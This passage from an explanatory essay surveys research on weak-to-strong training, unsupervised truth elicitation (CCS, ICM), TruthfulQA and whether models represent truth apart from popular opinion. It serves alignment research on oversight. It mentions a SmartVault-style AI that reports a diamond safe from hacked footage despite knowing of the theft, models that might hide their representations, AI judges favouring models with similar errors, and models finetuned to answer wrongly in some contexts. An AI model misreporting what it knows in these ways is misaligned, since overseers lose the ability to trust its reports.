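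No method could have found this preference without labels, so the failure isn't specific to ICM. But it shows that coherence alone doesn't determine the answer. Labels that always favoured the sun would have contained no contradictions, and after a few examples the model could probably have predicted the rest. The model's existing idea of a good poem was just as coherent, and the score didn't favour the sun over it.

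"Salient" also means something slightly different here than in the banana experiment. A model presumably registers the word "sun" as easily as "Banana", but Wen and colleagues mean that the model doesn't connect the sun with the quality of a poem. A probe on the activations can pick up a prominent feature that has nothing to do with the question. ICM works through the model's answers to a prompt, so it is more likely to find something the model associates with the question. This protection is limited, since prompting methods also classified political statements by their leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy.

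### From unsupervised methods to the confidence loss

The methods differ in three respects that matter for weak-to-strong training:

| | CCS | ICM | Auxiliary confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside labels | None | None | Weak labels |
| What it rewards | Confident, opposite answers to the two texts of a pair | Labels that predict one another without contradictions | Agreement with the weak label and with the student's own rounded answer |
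| What it trains | A linear probe on a frozen model | The model, on the labels that the search found | The whole model |

Canavan and colleagues say weak-to-strong methods are based on similar confidence losses, but they didn't test any of those methods, or any method that finetunes the model. The auxiliary loss would become pure self-training only if α, the weight on the student's own answer, reached 1. α never exceeded 0.75 in the 2023 experiments, so the weak labels influenced training throughout. The unsupervised results show that self-training can amplify the wrong feature when nothing else guides it, but they don't show that this happened to the 2023 students.

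There is also evidence from 2023 that salience matters under weak supervision. Before training a student on weak labels for chat replies, OpenAI's researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations, with no information about which replies people preferred. They hoped this would make the relevant features more salient, and it raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. But the extra training may also have taught the student something new about chat replies, so salience isn't the only possible explanation.

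### What weak labels add

The best reply to the salience view is that even poor labels are evidence for the intended feature. Suppose 1,000 film reviews each end with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", and a supervisor labels 700 of them correctly, with errors unrelated to the word. A student that goes by sentiment matches 700 labels, while one that goes by the word matches about 500. The part of the loss that compares answers with labels therefore clearly favours sentiment, however prominent the word is. It also favours sentiment over Alice's opinion if that opinion is random.

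The warm-up of α helps too, because the labels can steer the student towards sentiment before the confidence term has much weight. Weak labels may also make the intended feature more salient. In the 2023 experiments, finetuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read with a linear probe.

The reply fails if the supervisor's errors follow the distracting feature. Suppose the supervisor often repeats the professor's answer in the maths problems, so that 850 of its 1,000 labels match that answer and only 700 are correct. The student can then fit the labels better by following the professor than by solving the problems, and the confidence term can reinforce this. The extreme case was the 2023 test that put the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which brought PGR close to zero. It resembled the experiment with Alice, except that the stated opinion matched every label.

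Labels also give the student little guidance if they are barely better than chance. If 520 of 1,000 labels are correct, the intended feature matches only 20 more labels than a random feature would on average, and the student may not have learned the task by the time its own answers gain influence. Even perfect labels give little guidance if a distracting feature nearly always coincides with the correct answer. For example, a classifier trained on images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts can do well by classifying the ground instead of the animal.

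Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this last problem mathematically. They call examples that break the usual pattern, such as a cow in a desert, the minority group. In their model, the supervisor learns from data with one share of minority examples, then labels data for the student that may have a different share. Given enough labels, the student always surpasses its supervisor if the two shares are equal. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

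The analysis assumes that both models can express the correct answer and that the student's representation at least partly separates the animal from its background. These assumptions favour the student, but a mismatch in the data can still cancel its advantage. Experiments on image benchmarks with real models supported the theory.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student after ordinary weak-to-strong training, using only the examples it is most confident about and a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, without any information about which examples belonged to the minority. The student's confidence can therefore favour the intended feature once weak labels have brought the student close enough to it.

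## How students answer questions that most people get wrong

A classifier that has learned to recognise pasture instead of cows does well until it is tested on a cow in a desert. Questions about popular misconceptions can similarly show whether a student has learned to give the typical human answer instead of the true one, because the two answers differ.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 claims and gets 70 right. Of the 30 wrong labels, 20 are individual slips on claims that most people would get right, and 10 are wrong because the supervisor shares a common misconception. Two students train on these labels. One ends up giving the typical human answer to every claim, while the other always gives the true answer. The table shows how many answers count as correct under three ways of scoring.

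| How the researchers score the answers | Weak labels | Typical-answer student | Truthful student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Against an answer key that shares the 10 misconceptions | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Against the truth, leaving out the 10 misconceptions | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

If the ceiling model gets full marks in all three cases, the typical-answer student has a PGR of 0.67 when graded against the truth, and the truthful student has a PGR of 1. When graded against the flawed key, the typical-answer student has a PGR of 1 and the truthful student has 0.5. When the questions about misconceptions are left out, both have a PGR of 1.

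The comparison between the two students therefore depends on just 10 claims, and a real benchmark may have far fewer. If 10 questions in 1,000 involve a misconception, the two students' scores differ by one percentage point. On a 1,000-question test, a score of around 85 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference would be easy to miss.

### What counted as correct in 2023

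Burns and colleagues took their 22 language benchmarks from earlier work. They list the sources and describe how they turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, but they don't discuss how the original answer keys were made. The tasks still give a fair idea of what a correct answer depends on.

| Kind of task | Datasets | What a correct answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and social judgement | ETHICS (four datasets), Social IQa | What people think of someone's behaviour |
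| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | The feeling a reader finds in a text |
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, MultiRC | A passage that comes with the question |
| Language | ANLI, CoLA, PAWS, WiC | The grammar or meaning of sentences |
| Everyday common sense | HellaSwag, MCTACO, PIQA | How ordinary events usually go |
| Science | SciQ, OpenBookQA, QuaRTz | Scientific facts |

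In moral judgement and sentiment tasks, the correct answer is more or less what people think it is. On the ETHICS dataset about justice, models were prompted to respond with 1 if a statement was "correct or just". A student that predicts what people would say will rarely be wrong there, unless the annotators held unusual views. In reading comprehension, the answer depends mainly on the passage, so popular beliefs seldom matter.

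Misconceptions are most likely in the science questions, but one only shows up if the popular wrong answer is among the options. Burns and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, taking the wrong ones from the original dataset. Many people, for example, would say that air is mostly oxygen, when it is mostly nitrogen. If the dataset offers "helium" as the wrong answer, both students will reject it and we learn nothing about how they differ.

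None of the 22 datasets is specifically about misconceptions, so we would expect either student to reach about the median PGR observed with the confidence loss, which was nearly 80 percent.

### TruthfulQA in 2021

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to contain questions that other benchmarks lack. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and threw out those that it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, but didn't test these on the model first.

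Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source, such as a Wikipedia page. A claim that is true only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false. "I don't know" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, which resembles GPT-3 but has different training data, was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

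We would expect this if a base model answers by default with a prediction of human text, because larger models predict text better. But small models may also have looked truthful because their answers contained so little information. Lin and colleagues partly checked this with a multiple-choice version, which measures the probability a model assigns to the true and false reference answers. Truthfulness still declined with model size, and no model did significantly better than guessing. Odd phrasing doesn't explain the decline either, because larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception.

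The selection of questions is harder to rule out as a cause. Removing the questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right was bound to lower that model's score. GPT-Neo/J also declined, even though the researchers didn't filter the questions against it. But it is similar enough to GPT-3 that it may have had some of the same weaknesses.

The human score came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It shows that people can look up most of the true answers, but it doesn't measure what they believe beforehand. The questions were also meant to be ones that *some* people get wrong, so for part of the benchmark the typical human answer may well be the true one.

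Even a perfectly truthful student might not score 100 percent. Two outside researchers who checked the reference answers seemed to disagree with 6 or 7 percent of them, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' mistakes.

These scores are out of date. Models released soon afterwards did better, though still much worse than the human participant. By 2025, researchers could get an open model to sort TruthfulQA's answers into true and false with about 91 percent accuracy, without showing it any correct labels. Sorting answers is easier than writing them, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 58 percent.

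### TruthfulQA without labels

The 2025 result comes from internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method by which Wen and colleagues had a base model label a dataset by itself. On TruthfulQA, the only rule about contradictions is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. This rule can't decide between truth and popular belief, as four claims are enough to show:

| Claim | Labels that follow the truth | Labels that follow popular belief |
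|---|---|---|
| Coughing can stop a heart attack | False | True |
| Coughing can't stop a heart attack | True | False |
| Breaking a mirror brings bad luck | False | True |
| Breaking a mirror doesn't affect your luck | True | False |

Neither set of labels contradicts itself. The outcome depends on which set the base model finds more predictable.

To escape a bad start, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, the probability for a drop of 5 is 61 percent at the first step and about 2 percent after 1,000 steps.

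Wen and colleagues then finetuned Llama models on the labels the search had found, and compared these models with ones finetuned on labels from other sources. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

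On TruthfulQA, the same base model scored only about 60 percent when the researchers simply prompted it, and a CCS probe reached 63 percent. The researchers thought their results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment after removing the labels from the files. One of them also replicated the findings independently with a different model and different code.

ICM should have done much worse if the model's most coherent idea of "true" had been "what people say". In a further test with a smaller Llama model, the search started from labels that were all wrong, so any popular falsehood among them was initially labeled "true". Accuracy dropped only moderately. The search didn't settle on popular belief, though a few wrong labels would have only a weak influence on it.

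This is good evidence against the simplest version of the typical-answer view, in which a model falls back on whatever people say most often. It is much weaker evidence against the view that a model imitates careful writers. Someone has usually corrected a misconception famous enough to be in TruthfulQA, and the benchmark's sources include Wikipedia pages. A model could label the claim about coughing correctly because it has learned how hearts work, or because its training data included text calling the claim a myth.

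The prompt also suggests a careful writer, because every example ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False", and people who write that way are often checking facts. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the method, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to supply something like a task description, because the method gives them limited control over the resulting model. The test with poems about the sun showed that the method can't discover an arbitrary preference.

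Llama may even have seen the benchmark, which had been public for years. Wen and colleagues consider this less worrying because the prompted model did little better than guessing and because they had changed the format of the questions. They add that Llama seems less affected by leaked benchmarks than the Qwen models. But a low score before training doesn't rule out memorised answers, because the model might have memorised the corrections and not used them until the other labels in its prompt made the task clear.

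The shortcut of preferring answers that deny something could help here too. In the table of four claims, the rule "negative sentences are true" labels every claim correctly.

Another result suggests that ICM finds the model's own concept of correctness, including its mistakes. The researchers made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. Prompting a model with ICM's labels worked substantially better than prompting it with the second set. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels probably follow a pattern that fits that understanding too, but the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern is related to popular belief.

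None of these experiments used weak labels or the confidence loss, so they cover at most half of what happens in weak-to-strong training.

### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Wen and colleagues used a task that models do much better than people, which was to pick the blog post written by a man from a pair in which the other was by a woman. The posts came from a public collection whose bloggers had reported their own gender. Hardly anyone has written about whether a particular anonymous blog post sounds like a man's, whereas people do write about questions such as whether coughing stops heart attacks.

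Five annotators labelled 100 of the test pairs and were right 60 percent of the time. The model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80 percent of the time. If it did equally well on those 100 pairs, it must have been right on at least 20 of the 40 that people got wrong, so it wasn't just predicting the annotators' guesses. With 100 pairs, the human score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is less than the gap of about 20 points.

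The model's skill probably came from human text. Blogs, letters and articles often reveal whether a man or a woman wrote them, and a model that learns the typical differences will predict such text better. The test therefore shows that a model trained to predict people's text can use patterns in it without being limited to the conclusions that people draw.

People are bad at telling who wrote these posts, but they share no misconception about them. The task therefore doesn't test whether a student chooses a fact over a popular belief, and a student that tends to repeat famous myths might do just as well on it.

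The experiment included a small test in which the researchers put 48 examples labelled by the human annotators into the model's prompt. Only 53.8 percent of these labels were right, and the model did worse than it did with ICM's labels. The weak labels kept the model from fully using an ability it had. The researchers didn't use a confidence loss in this test, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

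Common opinion can be useful in a different task. In the Alpaca dataset, people choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, and the correct answer in the test set is the majority choice of four people. Llama reached 65.5 percent accuracy when trained on labels from one person per example, and 68.0 percent when trained on ICM's labels. The model's own standard for a good reply matched the majority slightly better than the standard it learned from individual raters. A student that falls back on the typical human answer should be good at this task, which is like correcting the 20 individual slips in the opening example.

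### The moves people played and the best moves

Chess puzzles also help separate what people do from what is correct. The pretraining text of the 2023 students included many games by players with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of at least 1800. These games record the moves people played, while the answer to a puzzle is the best move. Burns and colleagues gave their students each puzzle as the list of moves that led up to it, in the same format as the games. A student could therefore get a puzzle wrong by continuing the list as a good amateur would, instead of working out the best move.

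How often the two would differ depends on the puzzle. Puzzles have Elo ratings too, based on how people do when they try to solve them. Under the standard formula, the chance that a player rated R solves a puzzle rated P is

1 / (1 + 10^((P − R)/400))

One example puzzle in the paper is rated 695, and a player rated 1800 would solve it 99.8 percent of the time. Another is rated 2253, and the same player would solve it about 7 percent of the time. These figures are rough, partly because a rating covers a puzzle's whole sequence of moves and the students only had to find the first. But they show that people usually get easy puzzles right, just as they usually know that cats are mammals. Only hard puzzles can reveal much about the difference between good moves and human moves.

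The most relevant result comes from a side experiment in which Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles, without any weak labels. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, the finetuned models did about as well as they had before finetuning, when they just continued the game, or slightly worse. They did improve on puzzles of medium difficulty, often on those rated up to 1500 or higher, even when all their training puzzles were rated below 900 or 1200.

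This would happen if the models learned to find the moves that good players find easily, and went on predicting human moves when the position got difficult. It would also happen if they were trying to find the best move and weren't good enough at chess. The published scores give the share of correct first moves, but to tell the explanations apart, we would also need to know whether the wrong moves were the ones a strong amateur would have played.

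Burns and colleagues report results for the confidence loss only on the language benchmarks, not on chess. The loss splits each batch evenly, which doesn't suit a task where the student has to write out a move. In chess, passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size before training the largest one worked best. So the chess results don't show what the confidence loss makes a student fall back on.

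Some models have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so they can go beyond what people have written. But this doesn't show that a student draws on such knowledge when it overrides a weak label. The students on the 2023 language benchmarks answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning, and a student answering that way might give a familiar answer even if it could have worked out a better one.

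### Biases that survive finetuning

People make errors of judgment as well as holding false beliefs. Many prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two rates mean the same thing. If a student falls back on what it learned from human text, it might repeat errors like this too.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from its pretraining or from later finetuning. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions with example responses, one previously used to finetune each model. They finetuned both models on both sets, and repeated every combination three times with different random seeds.

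They then measured 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget or resource the model would allocate to some purpose. In the triggering prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model leans the way people do and negative if it leans the opposite way.

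The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a profile and measured the distances between profiles. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretraining and 1.33 between models with different pretraining. Sharing instruction data made less difference, with distances of 1.24 between models that shared it and 1.28 between those that didn't. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

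So finetuning changed the models' answers, but pretraining had already determined most of the differences between their biases. All three views of what a student falls back on are compatible with that, but the direction of the biases is more informative. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After each was finetuned on its usual data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the data, most of the T5 models still had positive scores and most of the OLMo models still had negative scores.

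Both models had learned from human text, but only one tended to answer the way people do. Itzhak and colleagues therefore give some reason to doubt that a model simply inherits the typical human answer. Its answers may depend on which text it saw or how it learned from that text.

The evidence has clear limits. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so any of these could explain their different biases. Both models are small and old by current standards. Some scores varied considerably between random seeds, so the researchers relied on averages. The instruction data contained no weak labels that contradicted the models' habits, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to such labels.

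### Errors that supervisor and student share

In the opening example, the typical-answer student shared the supervisor's 10 misconceptions and could never correct them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared errors matter in weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss.

The similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on about 68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they match on 84, and their similarity is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5. The full version also accounts for how confident the models are.

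The researchers trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language benchmarks from 2023. Students improved less when their errors before training resembled the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, so similarity accounts for only about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

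Goel and colleagues also looked at the test questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed:

| Who is right | How often the student is right |
|---|---|
| The ceiling model, but not the supervisor | 71.9% |
| The supervisor, but not the ceiling model | 42.2% |

Because these are yes-or-no questions, a student that is wrong when the supervisor is right has contradicted it. The students therefore contradicted the supervisor in about 72 percent of the cases where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor was wrong, and in about 58 percent of the cases where the reverse was true. They corrected many of the supervisor's errors but also rejected many of its correct answers. Goel and colleagues write that, on unseen questions, a student "falls back more often to its initial priors" than on the questions it trained on.

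This is some of the most direct evidence that a student falls back on priors of its own, and it shows that those priors are often wrong. It doesn't show what they consist of, because a mistaken belief, a popular answer and a distracting feature would all affect these figures in the same way. The benchmarks again contain few misconceptions.

Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Question difficulty explained little of this similarity. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from the same text. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case capable models that all give the correct answer would appear to share an error. The study compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show that their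 mistakes are also becoming more like people's.

Similar errors can also distort the scoring. The researchers had nine models judge whether exam answers were correct, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the exam, 51 percent to 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a judge's errors included a popular misconception, a student that answered correctly would probably lose marks.

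## Whether models represent truth separately from common opinion

A student can choose the truth over common opinion only if it represents the two separately. If the only truth-like feature in its activations represented "people would say this is true", the student would repeat popular misconceptions even if it honestly reported everything it had worked out. Test scores are of little use for checking this because truth and common opinion agree on nearly every benchmark question, so some researchers look for separate features inside models instead.

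Collin Burns and colleagues showed in 2022 that CCS could often sort statements into true and false using only a model's unlabelled activations. Burns stressed that this result didn't separate what a model believes from what a person would say. He guessed that models at the time only had features that very roughly matched what a human would say is true. He expected models that knew more than people to also have a feature for what they themselves believed.

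### Why a model might keep track of the truth

Suppose someone gives a future model a list of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then one more question of the same kind. Burns expected the model to answer the last question correctly, provided it knew the answer in any reasonable sense, because a good predictor should continue a series of correct answers with another correct one. Burns argued that to make this prediction, the model would need to represent whether an answer is true, much as it represents the tone of a film review to predict the next sentence.

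People can't write such a list, so pretraining on human text never directly rewards a model for continuing one. Burns's remedy was to prompt or train the model so that it gave some probability to the text coming from a truthful writer who knew more than any person.

One reader asked whether knowing the truth would ever help a model predict text better than knowing the views of the most accurate writers. A model that tracked those views could extend them to new questions, but would be wrong wherever the writers shared a mistaken belief. Burns thought the reader's concern was probably right by default in many settings. He still expected the truth to improve predictions in some settings, such as the list of hard questions, and suspected that this would be enough.

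He also worried that a model's knowledge might have no connection to language. MuZero, for example, plays board games better than any person without putting positions into words. Similarly, a language model might work out how a bridge carries its load without computing whether the sentence "the bridge will hold" is true. The model would then have the knowledge, but no probe could find a feature for the sentence's truth.

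### How many features behave like truth

If a model does represent its own beliefs, researchers still have to distinguish the feature that represents them from other truth-like features. Burns expected few such features, because on a random question it may help a model to track whether a statement is true and whether people think it is, but it rarely helps to track whether Bill Gates in particular would think so. Burns proposed listing these features by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for one uncorrelated with those already found.

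He imagined that one to three bits of information would then be enough to identify the right candidate. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so three bits can distinguish eight candidates and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. He thought even ten bits would be manageable.

Weak labels could supply these bits. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and errs at random, each label carries at most about 0.12 bits, so choosing among 1,024 candidates takes at least 84 labels. But a label helps only if the candidates give different answers to the question. If 1 percent of 10,000 training questions involve a misconception, only 100 labels can help separate truth from common opinion. Those would be more than enough to choose between two features if the supervisor's errors on those questions were random. But if the supervisor shares most of the misconceptions, the same labels are evidence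 for the common-opinion feature.

Another reader thought that a model could have far more truth-like directions than Burns imagined. If the model stores each fact on a separate axis, where "coughing can stop a heart attack" is +1 and its denial is −1, a linear probe can give each axis a plus or a minus sign. Any choice of signs gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial. With three facts there are eight such probes. One follows the truth, another follows popular belief, and all eight are equally consistent. With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that such classifications always exist, but in this example even simple linear probes can produce them.

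The reader considered such a tidy layout unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Different combinations of these groups would also behave like truth. A third participant objected that the number of features can't grow exponentially, because a model has a limited number of parameters. The reply was that a truth-like direction only has to be one that a probe can find, whether or not the model computes it for its own use. Burns could therefore be right about how many truth-like features a model uses, even if a search for them also finds many others.

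*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a post that examines these claims, reports that even random probes reach relatively high accuracy, and that CCS doesn't find a unique accurate direction because there are many. This weakens the plan to list the candidates. But two different directions can both sort statements fairly well because they overlap with the same underlying feature, so the result doesn't show that models have many concepts of truth.

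### Testing for confidence on hard questions

Burns suggested a way to tell the last two candidates apart without labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own beliefs should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Researchers would then choose the feature with the more extreme probabilities.

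The table applies this idea to four invented cases. The last two columns show the confidence term of the auxiliary loss, before multiplying by α, for a student that answers from each feature. The threshold is 0.5, and lower values are better.

| Claim | Probability of "true" from human opinion | Probability of "true" from the model's belief | Confidence term, opinion | Confidence term, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
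| A conjecture that only the model has settled | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| A cat is a mammal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A popular myth that the model is sure is false | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A popular claim that the model thinks is probably false | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The test works on the conjecture, because people know that they don't know the answer. It can't tell the two features apart on the myth, since both give equally confident answers. On the last claim it picks the wrong feature, because it treats confidence as a sign of knowledge, and people are sure of something doubtful while the model's estimate is more careful.

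A reader raised this problem, noting that people may feel certain when they have been deceived or have missed a subtle fact that the model detected. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people have no real opinion. The reader accepted that this might work. Once researchers had identified the right feature on those questions, they could also use it to read the model's beliefs about popular myths.

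That last step assumes that one feature represents the model's beliefs about both kinds of question. A model might instead have a feature for the results of its own calculations, which gives confident answers about conjectures, and judge everyday medical claims from its training text. The test would select that feature, which might contain nothing about coughing. Researchers would need to check the selected feature on misconceptions whose correct answers they know. Burns also assumed that the model doesn't actively hide its representations.

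Finding suitable questions is difficult too, since researchers can't immediately check answers that nobody knows. One suggestion was to use scientific claims that are undecided now but likely to be resolved soon, then compare the model's answers with the results. New theorems proved by models could supply other questions, because a program can check a proof that no person had found.

The confidence loss resembles Burns's test but applies to every training question, including those the test doesn't suit. The 2023 benchmarks used questions that people can answer, so they included few cases like the conjecture, where confidence favours knowledge over opinion. On ordinary facts the confidence loss favours neither, and on claims that people believe too firmly it can favour opinion. It can also reward confidence about questions that have no definite answer, as Canavan and colleagues saw with similar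 unsupervised methods.

Training can also make a student more confident without changing what its answers are based on. A feature that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 has log-odds of about 0.4. If the student multiplies the log-odds by ten, the probability rises to about 0.98 and the confidence term falls almost to zero. Scaling up the log-odds reduces this term for any probability other than exactly 0.5. So a student that goes by human opinion can reach a low loss on many hard questions by exaggerating a slight leaning. Burns's test is less vulnerable to this problem if researchers hold the probes fixed and compare each one's confidence on hard questions with its confidence on easy ones.

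Other consistency checks might do better on misconceptions. One reader proposed testing whether a feature that accepts both "P" and "if P, then Q" also accepts "Q". Someone who repeats that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck might still deny that a friend who broke one last spring is unlucky today. A feature for popular sayings would probably fail this check more often than one for what a capable model believes. But a coherent false worldview or the views of careful writers who share a mistake would also pass.

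### Whether the truth is simpler than the loss-minimising answer

Models learn to give whatever answer minimises their loss. A commenter who worked on eliciting latent knowledge agreed with much of Burns's argument but thought the central question was whether it is simpler for a model to report the truth or to use its knowledge to compute the loss-minimising answer.

If a model represents truth along a single direction, a probe can read it with one weighted sum. Predicting what would look true to a particular labeller takes more steps, because it depends on what the labeller can see and what mistakes they make. A training method that favours simple solutions would then tend to find the honest one, with or without labels. The commenter therefore didn't expect other truth-like features to be much of a problem if the representation of truth was very simple.

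The simplicity argument helps explain why students in weak-to-strong training don't copy all of their supervisor's mistakes, even though copying them would minimise the loss on the labels. It is less convincing when the alternative to truth is common opinion. A model pretrained on human text may already represent what people think along a single direction. If so, reading off common opinion would take one weighted sum, just as reading off truth would, and simplicity would not favour truth.

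Even without such a feature, imitating people could be simpler. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI whose picture of the world doesn't contain concepts such as "tree". To answer a person's questions, it has to translate its picture into the person's. The easiest way may be to generate the observations its picture predicts, such as a video, and then work out what a person would infer from them. In the SmartVault story, an AI that did this would say the diamond was safe, because a person would infer that from the hacked footage, even though the AI knew about the theft.

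The commenter gave better than even odds that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for models up to somewhat beyond human level, and thought that every approach of this kind would fail only in strange circumstances. Burns put the probability at 75 to 80 percent and guessed that the commenter might be at 60. But his own figure was for the broader claim that either a superhuman model will represent the truth much as current models represent truth-like features, or developers could easily change a model so that it does. He said that most of his probability came from the second part. That leaves less than 40 percent for an unchanged model, such as the ordinary base models that the students in the 2023 experiments started as.

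They also disagreed about how surprising the CCS results were. The commenter expected any model to have an easily readable feature close to what it would output, and noted that CCS had closed only about half of the gap between simple prompting and a probe trained on correct labels. That gap was hard to interpret, because a probe may use correct labels to learn what the task is as well as to find what the model already represents. Burns agreed that such a feature was likely, but would have expected that finding it required labels.

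### How a truth feature can form

The study by Ravfogel and colleagues is relevant to the second step of Burns's argument, that predicting text makes a model represent truth. They trained small models on their artificial two-fact passages, in which the facts were either both correct or both random.

In the main setting, there were 512 subjects and 512 possible attributes, and 99 percent of the passages were correct. The models memorised the facts within 1,000 training steps, but at that stage they predicted the memorised attribute even after a false statement. The truth feature appeared only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million passages. At about the same time, the models became less sure of the memorised attribute when the first fact was wrong.

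Because so little of the text was false, a truth feature could in theory improve prediction by only about 0.08 bits per passage. When 99.9 percent of passages were correct, the possible improvement was about 0.01 bits, and the feature still emerged, but later. It didn't emerge when every passage was correct. This supports Burns's idea that a small improvement in prediction is enough for a model to develop such a feature.

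The feature works by comparing the text with the model's memory. When the model reads "the capital of France is Paris", it retrieves the memorised capital and in effect subtracts the city in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a vector with a smaller magnitude. The model then rescales every vector to the same magnitude, which enlarges whatever remains, including its prediction of the next fact. A match therefore makes that prediction more confident. In the one-layer model, a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones only after this rescaling.

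The comparison detects agreement with memory, and the "correct" fact here is the most frequent one. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the truth found in large language models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

Suppose 70 of 100 passages about coughing repeat the myth and 30 correct it. The myth is true by that definition, and a model that memorised the more common version would treat the 30 corrections as signs of an unreliable writer. The experiment couldn't produce this outcome because its false attributes were random, so no single error could become common. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false claims in real text have their own patterns.

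A model trained on real text might still learn to agree with the 30 who correct the myth. If they are also right about capitals, chemistry and dates, while those who repeat the myth make more mistakes, the model could learn a feature for reliable text that marks the myth as false, even though the correction is less common. This feature would differ from majority opinion but would still depend on what the most accurate writers say. The experiment had no minority of accurate writers, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn such a feature.

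The same stages appeared in small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. Each training example paired two true sentences or two false ones. By the end of training, the last layer separated true and false sentences almost perfectly.

They also tested Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text:

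- A linear probe separated true sentences about people's languages from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy in all the middle and late layers.
- After two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer to the next question about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones.
- When the researchers shifted the activations in one layer from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, the correct answer usually became more likely, even after false sentences.

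The last result shows that the direction affects the model's output, so it is more than a pattern that a probe happens to pick up. But people rarely share false beliefs about whether someone speaks French. The true answer is also the most common one in text, so the direction could represent either truth or common opinion. Earlier studies that Ravfogel and colleagues cite found that truth directions often carry over from one subject to another, but that they can shift when sentences contain negation and may depend on the dataset. A direction found on data about capitals and languages may therefore represent something else when a probe applies it to misconceptions.

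### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can finetune a "quirky" model to answer correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others, then test whether a probe still recovers the correct answer when the model's output is wrong.

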